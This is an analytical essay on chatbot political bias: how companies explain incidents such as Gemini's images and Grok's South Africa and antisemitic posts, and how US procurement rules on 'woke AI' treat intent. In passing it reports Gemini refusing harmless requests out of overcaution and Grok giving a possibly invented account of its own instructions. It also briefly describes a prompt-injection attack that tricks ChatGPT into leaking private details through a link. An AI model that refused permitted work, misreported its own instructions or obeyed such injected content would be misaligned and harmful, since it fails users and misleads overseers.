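Companies often explain a bias only after someone complains. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested explanations of this kind as apologies from a chatbot. In their story, a woman called Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have said the same to a boy. The 162 participants then compared three replies, all of which went on to suggest careers in engineering:

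- a bare "I'm sorry"
- an apology explaining that the assumption reflected stereotypes and biases in the chatbot's training data
- an apology recognising that biased recommendations can limit people's choices unfairly

Participants clearly preferred the apology that recognised the harm. The one that blamed the training data did not do significantly better than the bare "I'm sorry" (p = 0.333), and some people thought the chatbot was making excuses. But in another story, the chatbot got the time of a booking wrong and explained that it had failed to account for the time zone, which was its own mistake. Participants preferred this explanation to both alternatives. People may respond better to an explanation that admits fault than to one that places the fault elsewhere.

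The wording could also have put people off, because the explanation repeated the stereotype about women and teaching, and a few participants found it sexist. But the dislike of excuses fits with Gaba and colleagues' interviews, in which people blamed the data for gender stereotypes and still expected developers to fix them. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists explanation, accepting responsibility and promising to improve as separate parts of an apology, and "the data was biased" provides only the explanation.

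Whether admitting fault helps may depend on how human the system seems. Ashktorab and colleagues describe earlier research by Kim and Song in which humanlike systems regained more trust when they blamed themselves, and machine-like systems when they blamed something external. People who think of ChatGPT as a companion could therefore want it to admit fault, while those who think of it as software might accept an explanation that blames the data.

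Participants also wrote about their reactions to the biased answer. About 12% of the comments blamed the chatbot's programming, 10% blamed the user and 9% blamed the training data, while 40% treated the bias as a minor error. Few participants mentioned data, even though all of them saw the apology that blamed it at some point in the study. "Programming" is ambiguous, since a person can blame the code without thinking that anyone wanted a sexist chatbot.

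The researchers asked participants whether chatbots were responsible for their own actions. In 31% of the comments, participants pointed to the humans who create, control or use chatbots. One wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." In another 39%, participants described chatbots as mere code that cannot act for itself. People who hold either view may find an apology in the chatbot's own voice misplaced.

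None of these studies compared admitting a political bias with denying it. Ashktorab and colleagues did include a chatbot that insisted it was right, but only to check that participants were paying attention.

### Whether an explanation changes the cause people name

No study appears to have measured whether an explanation can convince people who believe developers wanted a chatbot's bias that it came from the data instead. The experiments measured persuasion, trust or preference, and the few that recorded what people thought caused the bias did not compare their answers before and after a disclosure. None tested the side-effect explanation by telling people that a chatbot's political lean resulted from training it to be safe or polite.

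A direct test would show everyone the same slanted answers but give each group a different explanation for them, including a deliberate decision by the company. Researchers would then ask separately about cause, intent and responsibility. In Shi and colleagues' interviews, people who overlooked a manipulation or thought it normal more often blamed the model or the user. A disclosure that draws attention to a bias could therefore lead more people to blame the company, even if it also convinces them that nobody intended it.

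Who gave the explanation would matter, too. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants learned about skewed data from academics with no obvious reason to protect OpenAI. The same explanation would probably be less convincing from OpenAI.

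## Public incidents in which users and developers gave different explanations

When a chatbot misbehaves in public, users have usually settled on their own explanations by the time its developer comments. Between February 2024 and September 2026, this happened to Google, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the US government. Outsiders have been able to check part of what the developer said in only some of these cases.

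### Gemini's pictures of people

Early in February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to draw people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users found it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people. According to Brookings, conservatives blamed Big Tech's "woke" agenda. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* describes some critics who saw a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture and other people who saw an honest attempt at variety that had gone wrong.

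Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on Thursday 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the results were not "what we intended". According to Raghavan, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google wanted, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

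Google and its critics agreed that the company had deliberately made Gemini's pictures more diverse, but they disagreed about how far it had meant to go. A company would seem to have little reason to want pictures of Black Nazis, which offend people on every side, so the explanation that the historical images were an unintended side effect is convincing.

Excess caution only partly explains Gemini's refusals. It could lead a model to refuse requests that mention ethnicity, but it doesn't explain why the refusals people noticed involved requests for images of white people. Raghavan gave "a white veterinarian with a dog" as an example of a request that Gemini should follow exactly. Google published no test results showing whether requests for other groups failed as often.

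Raghavan also reminded readers that language models hallucinate and that Gemini "will make mistakes". This error explanation fits poorly because the pictures kept going wrong in the same direction.

Google said it had not foreseen the harm, whereas the chairman in Knobe's story had. That is a defence against the charge of intent but not of carelessness, since a tester who asked for a few historical scenes would probably have found the problem before release. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, more or less conceded the carelessness in a staff memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024). He wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", called this "completely unacceptable" and promised better checks before launches.

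Pichai had admitted to bias but not to a motive for it, and the dispute continued after he apologized. Brookings says the incident first drew public attention to political bias in generative AI. The White House later took up the complaint about "woke" AI and issued an executive order on the subject.

### The name ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the conversation whenever it had to write "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the failure raised concerns that technology companies were using their products to censor information.

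Some Reddit users suspected that ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer" was connected to David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family. He told the Guardian that he had never asked OpenAI to remove his name and that conspiracy theories were driving the story. ZME Science points out that ChatGPT would still talk freely about "David de Rothschild", so blocking "David Mayer" would have done little to hide him.

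OpenAI called the problem a glitch. A spokesperson said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and by 3 December ChatGPT could write the name again.

Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names that stopped ChatGPT in the same way. None of them caused trouble in OpenAI's tools for programmers, which use the same kind of model without the consumer product's filters. So the training data doesn't explain the failures. The model could write the names, but OpenAI had placed a filter between it and the user.

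The first name on the list was probably Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely said that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed wrongdoing by others. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. The list also included Jonathan Turley, a law professor and Fox News contributor about whom ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal. Legal caution does not fully explain the list, though. Mark Walters was not on it, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation. The Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain was on it and said he had not asked to be.

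The people who suspected censorship were wrong about Rothschild, but OpenAI did keep a hidden list of names. Calling the incident an error was accurate for David Mayer, whose name should not have been on the list, but not for the list itself. Instagram influencers who suspected shadowbanning were also partly right.

The case also shows that repeating a question to a chatbot can rule out chance without showing whether the company intended the result. ChatGPT failed on "David Mayer" every time because of a mistake the company had built into the product.

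After the fix, the other names still caused ChatGPT to fail. When asked what had happened, it replied that it was not sure and that it could normally mention any name not related to something harmful or private, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024).

The argument about Mayer soon died down, but the argument about the filter continued. Turley complained that ChatGPT had falsely accused people and then "effectively erased" them. OpenAI would not discuss individual cases and said only that ChatGPT may withhold information to protect someone's privacy. If that was the reason, explaining why it had blocked a name could have exposed the complaint it was trying to keep private. Users could not tell whether OpenAI was protecting someone's privacy or covering something up.

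### Grok and South Africa

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of Musk's social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. President Trump says the country's white Afrikaner minority faces genocide, which the South African government strongly denies.

When some users asked Grok why, it replied that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to accept the story (Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*). This was weak evidence, because a model can invent an account of its own instructions. Newsday reported a better argument from the computer scientist Jen Golbeck. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had "hard-coded" them. Training can also make a model repeat itself, but it does not explain why Grok suddenly gave the same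 political speech in reply to unrelated questions.

xAI agreed that someone had given Grok an instruction. In a statement late on 15 May, it described an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the previous day. According to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025), the company attributed the change to an employee and said that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Whoever made it had got around the company's review of prompt changes, as xAI told the public in a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

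The deliberate-design explanation was right about the replies, because someone at xAI wanted Grok to take a position on South Africa and wrote an instruction to make it do so. People still disputed whether the company shared that person's intention, and xAI did not name the employee.

Critics had an obvious reason to suspect Musk himself, since he grew up in South Africa. That gives him a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that he ordered the change. A better reason to doubt xAI's explanation is that the company had also blamed its staff in February 2025, after Grok received an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Trump. An outsider could conclude that xAI was protecting its owner, or that it had so little control over its most important instructions that employees could twice rewrite them for political reasons. The public evidence does not settle which is right.

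xAI promised closer monitoring and published Grok's system prompts, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports. Readers of the published prompt can check the current instructions, but they can't learn from it who wrote the earlier one. Grok soon caused another argument by questioning the death toll of the Holocaust. When The Decoder covered those replies, xAI had not made clear whether the same change had caused them.

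### Grok's antisemitic posts

On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. The following Tuesday, Grok posted messages that praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. X deleted some of the posts several hours later. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan, and Grok's remarks about Polish politicians led to a complaint to the European Commission.

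Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, thought that recent changes to Grok had encouraged it to reproduce toxic content. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), he pointed out that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word. On this account, a developer can choose the exact wording of an instruction without knowing what the model will do with it.

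Within five days, Musk and his company gave three different explanations for Grok's antisemitic posts. On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which placed part of the blame on users (CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*).

By 12 July, xAI had apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" and traced it to an update that was active for 16 hours. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had introduced "deprecated code", meaning code no longer intended for use, which made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. Grok's instructions included a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) adds that the update was meant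 to make Grok behave more like a human.

On 13 July, Musk pointed to the training data as a cause. He wrote that the internet holds a great deal of left-wing "bullshit", much less of the right-wing kind and little in between (post reproduced by Maginative). This might help explain why developers struggle to keep a chatbot near the political centre, but it cannot explain why Grok began praising Hitler one Tuesday and stopped after the company reversed an update.

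The timing supports xAI's account, which combines two of the usual explanations. In this account, someone deliberately wrote an instruction to be blunt, and the praise for Hitler was an unwanted side effect. xAI also said that Grok received the instruction through an "unintended action", which makes its use an error. No outsider appears to have confirmed xAI's claim about old code.

The company also stressed that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". It had a commercial reason to say this, since it launched a new model, Grok 4, that same week. The statement may be accurate about what changed on 8 July, but the model still generated the posts, and it could do so only because it had been trained on text containing antisemitic ideas. Another model given the same instruction might have produced rude posts that were not antisemitic.

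There is no sign that xAI wanted Grok to produce the Hitler posts. Brookings describes a less publicised episode from the same month in which the evidence of intent is much stronger. An X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The next day, a new version of Grok answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning people have too few children to keep the population stable.

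Musk had publicly announced his motive. All of Malle and Knobe's conditions for judging an action intentional seem to be met, including skill, since Grok's answer changed as he wanted. Musk thought Grok's first answer was idiotic, so it presumably came from the model's training and not from anyone's plan.

Musk had much less control over Grok's politics in general, and seems to have only partly achieved the lean he had announced and worked towards. Brookings cites a New York Times comparison in which Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions between the May and July versions, especially on the economy and government. Brookings also gave Grok two political quizzes. Grok had moved clearly to the right on one, but its result on the other was still "establishment liberal".

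### A warning on Republican donation links

In March 2026, ChatGPT marked links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, as potentially unsafe, but not similar links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. OpenAI attributed this to a technical glitch, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

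A similar dispute had arisen in August 2025, when the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission demanded to know why Gmail was blocking Republican senders' messages while allegedly letting through similar Democratic ones. *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (Krebs on Security, 2025) reports that experts who track spam attributed the difference to how the messages were sent, not to Google's politics. The Republican fundraising platform WinRed had come to send mass email much more like a spammer than its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue, did. A filter can therefore block one party's messages more often even when it applies the same rule to both.

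Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), published less than two months before the dispute, describes a new security check. An attacker can try to trick ChatGPT into opening a web address that contains private details from the user's conversation. To prevent this, the system looks for the exact address in an index of pages already public on the web before ChatGPT opens a link automatically. If it finds no match, it may show a warning that the link is unverified. OpenAI had decided not to trust links just because they led to well-known sites, so a link to a famous organisation's site could also trigger the warning.

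If this check produced the warnings about WinRed, the index may have contained more of ActBlue's addresses than WinRed's, and the lean would then be a side effect of a security measure. This is a guess, because OpenAI's brief statement did not identify the tool or explain why the two platforms were treated differently. But OpenAI published its description of the check before the complaints, when it had no accusation to answer, so the description is better evidence than a later statement would have been.

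The OECD's entry, an AI-generated summary, classifies the incident as a malfunction. Judging by the public evidence, this explanation comes mainly from OpenAI. To check it, outsiders would need to know which addresses from each platform were in the index at the time.

### The government chatbot that stopped answering

President Trump launched a chatbot on the website America.gov on 29 September 2026 and called it "damn good". Its answers soon contradicted his false claim that he won the 2020 election. When asked about widespread fraud in that election, it replied that official assessments had not found fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, posted a screenshot of another answer, in which the chatbot said Joe Biden had won, and called it "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration".

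Schiff's joke works because nobody thought the administration wanted this answer. The chatbot drew on government records that contradicted the president. People can apparently accept that a chatbot's politics come from its sources when its answers embarrass its owner.

The next day, the chatbot answered the same question about fraud with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections". It still rejected Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

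News organisations reported the change with very different degrees of certainty. Fortune's headline for *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) said that the White House had made the chatbot stop answering. Raw Story's headline for *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) was just as definite, although the article's summary said only that the administration "appears to have changed" it. The Straits Times called the cause unclear. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some users got answers while others got refusals, which left open the possibility that the chatbot was merely inconsistent. Readers of different outlets could therefore have picked up different explanations without reasoning about the cause themselves.

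The White House told reporters that the site would "continue to be updated" to give Americans the most accurate information, but it neither admitted nor denied a change.

A deliberate change is the most likely explanation. The refusal reads like a rule, and it appeared within about a day of embarrassing coverage, far too soon for new training text to have caused it. Lotz also reported mixed answers, which is what users would see while a change was still rolling out.

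The purpose of the change is harder to establish. An official might have wanted to protect the president from correction, or might have decided that a government service should stay out of election disputes. The answer about inflation is evidence against a general order to stop contradicting Trump. But the 2020 election is one of the subjects on which he has most to gain from silence, so the change may still have been meant to protect him on that subject.

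### Who was right

Each of the four explanations was at least partly right in at least one incident. Deliberate design explains the South African replies and Musk's overnight correction. The side-effect explanation fits Gemini's historical pictures. OpenAI's filter blocked the name "David Mayer" by mistake.

Training data is the hardest cause to find among the famous cases, because its effects are steady and seldom make news. The best example is probably Grok's everyday answers, which leaned left in the ratings that Free Systems describes, in the same summer that Grok called itself MechaHitler. Musk had complained about "woke" AI for years, so he is unlikely to have designed Grok to lean left.

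People who suspected the developers were usually right that someone had made a choice. Google tuned Gemini for diversity, OpenAI kept a list of names, and someone at xAI added text about South Africa to the prompt. The critics were less often right about the purpose of these choices. Companies tended to stress that they had not intended the result and said little about the decision behind it. "Google did this on purpose" and "This wasn't what we intended" can both be true of the same Gemini picture, because Google could choose the tuning without intending every result.

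The incidents also suggest that a company's denial is more believable when outsiders can check it. Reporters found some support for OpenAI's account of the David Mayer incident by trying other names and comparing ChatGPT with the API. Outsiders found no support for xAI's account of the unnamed employee because they could not check who had changed the prompt.

### Cases that never become news

Famous incidents are a poor guide to how chatbots usually behave. A picture of a Black Nazi spreads because it is absurd, but a slightly warmer description of one Senate candidate may reach thousands of voters without anyone taking a screenshot. Someone who knew Grok only from the July 2025 headlines would have wrongly expected its ordinary answers to be far to the right.

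Biased answers from Grok are easier to notice because it answers many questions publicly on X, while most conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini stay private unless a user shares them. This may be one reason Grok appears so often in lists of scandals, and it means the number of incidents is not a fair measure of how biased each company's chatbot is.

Sudden changes in a chatbot probably also make deliberate design and error look more common as causes of bias than they are. People who learn about chatbot bias from the news hear about altered prompts and faulty updates far more often than about a gradual lean from training text, although the lean affects many more answers.

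Angry posts also do not show what most users believed. Elon University ran its poll two months after the argument over Gemini, which had seemed to be everywhere on social media, and found that most people were unsure whether AI systems were biased against either party. The poll did not mention Gemini, and there was no earlier survey to compare it with, so it cannot show whether the incident changed anyone's mind.

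No one appears to have asked people what they thought caused any of these failures, asked them again after the developer's statement, and published the results. Sales and usage figures would not show what people believed, because a person can believe that Google meant to insult her and still keep using Gemini.

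## What companies disclose and what governments demand

Some AI companies and the US government have published documents about political bias in chatbots in general, based on different ideas of where it comes from. OpenAI treats bias as a flaw in how its models behave and writes little about the cause. President Trump's order on "woke AI" describes it mainly as something developers build in.

### How OpenAI tests ChatGPT

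OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. The company wrote five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. On immigration, the neutral version was about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The angriest liberal version contained the phrase "racist border militarization", and the angriest conservative one began "Our country is being invaded".

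Another model, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI told it to look for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts
- echoing and amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering only one side when the user has not asked for that
- declining a political question without a valid reason

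OpenAI's score should be the same for an answer that leans left and one that leans equally far right, so the average cannot show whether ChatGPT favours Democrats. However, OpenAI found that angry liberal questions made its models less objective than angry conservative ones did. The models rarely dismissed a user's view, so they were probably going along with angry liberals more readily than with angry conservatives.

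Among older models, o3 had a worst-case bias score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had one of 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. OpenAI concluded that bias was infrequent and mild, yet Americans who rated o3's answers saw a left lean on nearly every topic. Both findings could be right, because a slight but regular lean would still produce a low score.

OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics. If only political answers can be biased in this way, then:

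share of political answers with bias = share of all answers with bias ÷ share of all answers that are political

If one answer in a hundred is political, at most 1% of political answers show bias (0.01% ÷ 1%). If only one in a thousand is political, the limit rises to 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that the low figure partly reflects how seldom people ask politically slanted questions, but it did not report what share of answers are political, which is needed to calculate the actual limit.

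The test also leaves out web search, which OpenAI regards as a separate system. The test would therefore not have covered ChatGPT's answer about the Michigan candidates, which relied on a partisan site.

OpenAI wrote that bias "emerges" when users put the model under pressure. That is closest to the error and side-effect explanations, although the company didn't commit to a cause. The article doesn't describe the training data or the instructions given to the people who rate answers. A reader who suspects deliberate design can learn how OpenAI wants ChatGPT to behave now, but not how it wanted o3 to behave when it trained that model. OpenAI can no longer claim to be unaware of any bias that the test detects, however.

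### Companies marking their own work

Anthropic published its own test at about the same time. According to Free Systems, Anthropic set "even-handedness" as the goal and released the code for others to use. Anthropic also reported results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document about the model's training, tests and risks. The results covered even-handedness, the ability to present opposing perspectives and how often the model refused to answer.

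Both companies used AI models to grade the answers, which makes the tests easy to repeat. Andrew Hall, who helped run the large study of how Americans perceive slant, called their work serious but objected that each company used its own model as the judge. A model might share the bias it is supposed to detect. Hall's research also found that models' grades often differed from ordinary readers' judgments. He argued that the public would be unlikely to trust even accurate grades, for the same reason that students don't grade their own exams. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, which competes with both companies, though he says his work there is unrelated.

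OpenAI's method partly addresses this. Its researchers wrote reference answers to the questions and used them to check the grader's scores. But OpenAI decided what those answers should look like, so the check mainly shows that the grader's scores match the company's idea of objectivity. Anthropic's open code helps more, because a sceptic can rerun the questions with a different grader.

Brookings criticised both tests as opaque, and asked whether companies could game them and whether any outsider had audited them. The criticism applies more to OpenAI's test, because Brookings found no way to reproduce it and little detail about how OpenAI wrote the questions.

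Hall's point about accuracy may weaken as models improve. One recent model matched nearly all of a Washington Post reporter's labels, though those labels were crude. Hall's point about trust would still hold, because someone who believes that OpenAI wants Democrats to win has little reason to accept an OpenAI model's assessment.

xAI disclosed something different when it published Grok's system prompts after the South Africa replies. Prompts bear more directly on intent than test scores do, but xAI was much less open about how Grok behaved. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, reviews its record in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026). xAI first released Grok 4 without a system card. A later document admitted to political bias without explaining in any useful detail what the company was doing about it, and the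 one for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias".

Training data gets the least attention. Hickok points out that GPT-5's system card covers the sources in one sentence, which lists public internet text, material from partners, and text from users and trainers. An outsider would need to know what the company filtered out, and why, to tell whether a bias came from the training data or from deliberate design.

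### The order on "woke AI"

Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. It begins by warning of "ideological biases or social agendas" that are "built into AI models". "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

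The order's first example is plainly Gemini, although the model isn't named. According to the order, the model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers because its developer had trained it to put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. The order omits Google's statement that the historical pictures were unintended.

In the other two examples, one model refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other races, and another said a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order includes no evidence that anyone wanted these answers. Excessive caution could have produced either of them.

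Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. It applies regardless of the developer's intent, so a false account of Viking history would violate it even if the error came from bad data.

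The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be neutral tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Under the same principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find them.

The order does not regulate what companies sell to the public. It defines a language model as one that generates text, so it mostly excludes image generators, even though its leading example came from one. Agencies were later told to apply the guidance to the paperwork for image tools where feasible.

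### What a buyer would have to prove

To show that a company had broken the rule about intentional encoding, an agency would first need an answer that contained a partisan judgment. It would then have to show that the developer put the judgment there on purpose, and that the user had not asked for it and could not easily have found it. Running thousands of test questions would help only with the first step.

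The order doesn't define "intentionally". The table gives one reading of how the rule would apply to different causes.

| Where the lean came from | Did the developer intentionally encode it? |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction to favour one party | Yes |
| Text that the developer chose for its politics | Probably, but the proof would be in the developer's records |
| Text that the developer chose because it was plentiful | No |
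| Safety training, with a lean that nobody foresaw | No |
| Safety training, with a lean that the developer measured and left in | Unclear |
| A malfunction | No |

The unclear case resembles the one in Knobe's experiment, where people called the side effect of a chairman's decision intentional mainly when it was harmful. Two procurement officials with the same file could therefore disagree about whether a chatbot's lean was intentional if only one of them thought it was harmful.

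An agency could avoid the problem by relying on the sentence about neutral tools, which does not mention the developer's intentions. A lean that a model absorbed from its training text might then break the rule too. But the word "manipulate" suggests a purpose, and it is odd to attribute a purpose to a model. The order contains a test of results and a test of intent, and agencies have to work out how to apply them together.

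In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget sent agencies guidance titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It lets an agency end a contract if the agency identifies a violation and the vendor "refuses to take corrective action." This makes it easier to punish a company, because the agency doesn't need to find out what the developer intended during training. Even if a bias began as an unforeseen side effect, if the company does nothing after the agency reports it, the company has chosen to keep it.

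### Which documents are enough

The order accommodates companies that disclose their political judgments. It told the budget office to let vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, test results or similar documents. Read alone, the rule about developers would even allow an openly partisan chatbot such as Arya, since Gab is open about its conservative principles. But Arya would still have to qualify as a neutral tool under the order's preceding sentence.

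The Office of Management and Budget divided the documents into those agencies must request and those they may request. The last column is an inference about what each document could reveal.

| Document | Must agencies request it? | What it could show about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on acceptable use | Yes | Almost nothing, since it covers what users may do |
| Summary card for the model, system or data | Yes | Perhaps an outline of training and some test scores |
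| User guides and a way to send complaints | Yes | Little, though complaints tell the developer about a lean |
| System prompts | No | Any political instruction in them |
| Types of output that filters block | No | Which subjects the developer decided to restrict |
| Results and methods of bias tests | No | Whether the developer knew about a lean |
| Changes made to satisfy foreign regulators | No | Whether another government influenced the answers |

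The documents that would reveal the most about intent are all optional. The instructions to raters are on neither list, though an agency could request them under a broad item about training steps that affect accuracy. Hickok also objects that the guidance does not cover where training data came from and lets vendors evaluate themselves. An earlier budget office memo had required independent evaluation when agencies buy AI.

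The restraint is somewhat justified, because many agencies buy chatbots through resellers, who may know little about how the developer trained the model. The order also directed officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

The exception for political judgments depends on what the "end user" can readily find, but the guidance mostly provides for disclosure to the agency buying the chatbot. A civil servant who gets a slanted answer from it may not know that the explanation is in a contract file.

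### From motives to results

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying rules. Since then, they have mostly moved away from asking what developers intended.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a contract clause published in May, requires that a chatbot not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The contractor must test for this, including with pairs of matching prompts where feasible, and fix any serious bias at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department can withhold payment or suspend the affected functions. The department can also ask for system prompts. The clause refers to intent only in its ban on intentionally embedding "partisan framing" in answers to general questions.

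The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, took longer to settle its wording. Its March draft repeated the ban on intentional encoding. The law firm Baker Botts warned in *GSA's New AI Clause* that the government could enforce the ban with benchmarks it did not have to disclose. The draft required only "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. GSA removed that qualification in June, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, so contractors would have to ensure that the system complied.

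The Business Software Alliance, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, protested to GSA that language models give probable answers and cannot be perfectly accurate. It asked for a standard of commercially reasonable effort, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). Civil liberties groups wanted the bias requirements removed. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that wrote to GSA with three other groups, called the requirements "ill-defined".

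GSA gave way on much of this in the final version, which took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, intentionally or not. The government may run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time.

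GSA's test is close to how people assign blame for accidents in the path model. A company can fail by being careless, and it can pass even with a biased chatbot if it made a reasonable attempt to prevent the bias.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded to the change with "Hallelujah", which became the title of Will (2026). She said the change showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation was less relieved, because "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had criticised the March draft, thought the final version left less room for political abuse but still let officials pressure vendors.

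The change at GSA does not repeal the order, and contractors must still provide documents about the principles if asked. On 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language to adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company could therefore sell the same chatbot to three agencies under a different standard at each.

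Grok has been an early test of whether the government will enforce any of these requirements. A coalition that includes Hickok's group told the budget office that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its replies about "white genocide" and the Holocaust. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". As of late March, Hickok wrote, the administration had taken no such action and was expanding its use of Grok, which was available on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users.

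Those replies came before the order, and one of them followed an instruction that xAI called unauthorised, so they would not prove that the company later broke a contract. They would still justify examining the current model carefully. Such a review is less likely under existing contracts, because agencies need to add the new terms only where practicable or before extending a contract. xAI's contract ran for 18 months from September 2025.

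### What each side is afraid of

Conservatives who believe that companies design chatbots to lean left can point to Google's tuning of Gemini and to the left lean that readers from both parties see in most models. But the lean itself is weak evidence that companies intended it, since even Gab's Arya mostly argued for the left when it took a side in the Washington Post's test.

Many Democrats also fear deliberate design, but they worry that companies will tilt their products to the right to please the administration. Brookings lists reasons for suspicion, including Mark Zuckerberg's apology for "too much censorship" at Meta, a plaque with a gold base that Apple's Tim Cook gave Trump, and Amazon's $40 million fee for a documentary about Melania Trump. These show that executives wanted the president's goodwill, but not that anyone changed a chatbot, and Brookings found a clear move to the right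 only in Grok. However, it ran its tests in 2025, before agencies had written the principles into most contracts, so the financial pressure on companies has grown since.

The administration has also used the word "woke" for things other than biased answers. 商傳媒 reported that Trump called Anthropic a radical-left, woke company over its dispute with the Pentagon, which was about what customers could do with Claude. If officials can use the word that broadly, companies have reason to fear vague rules about ideology.

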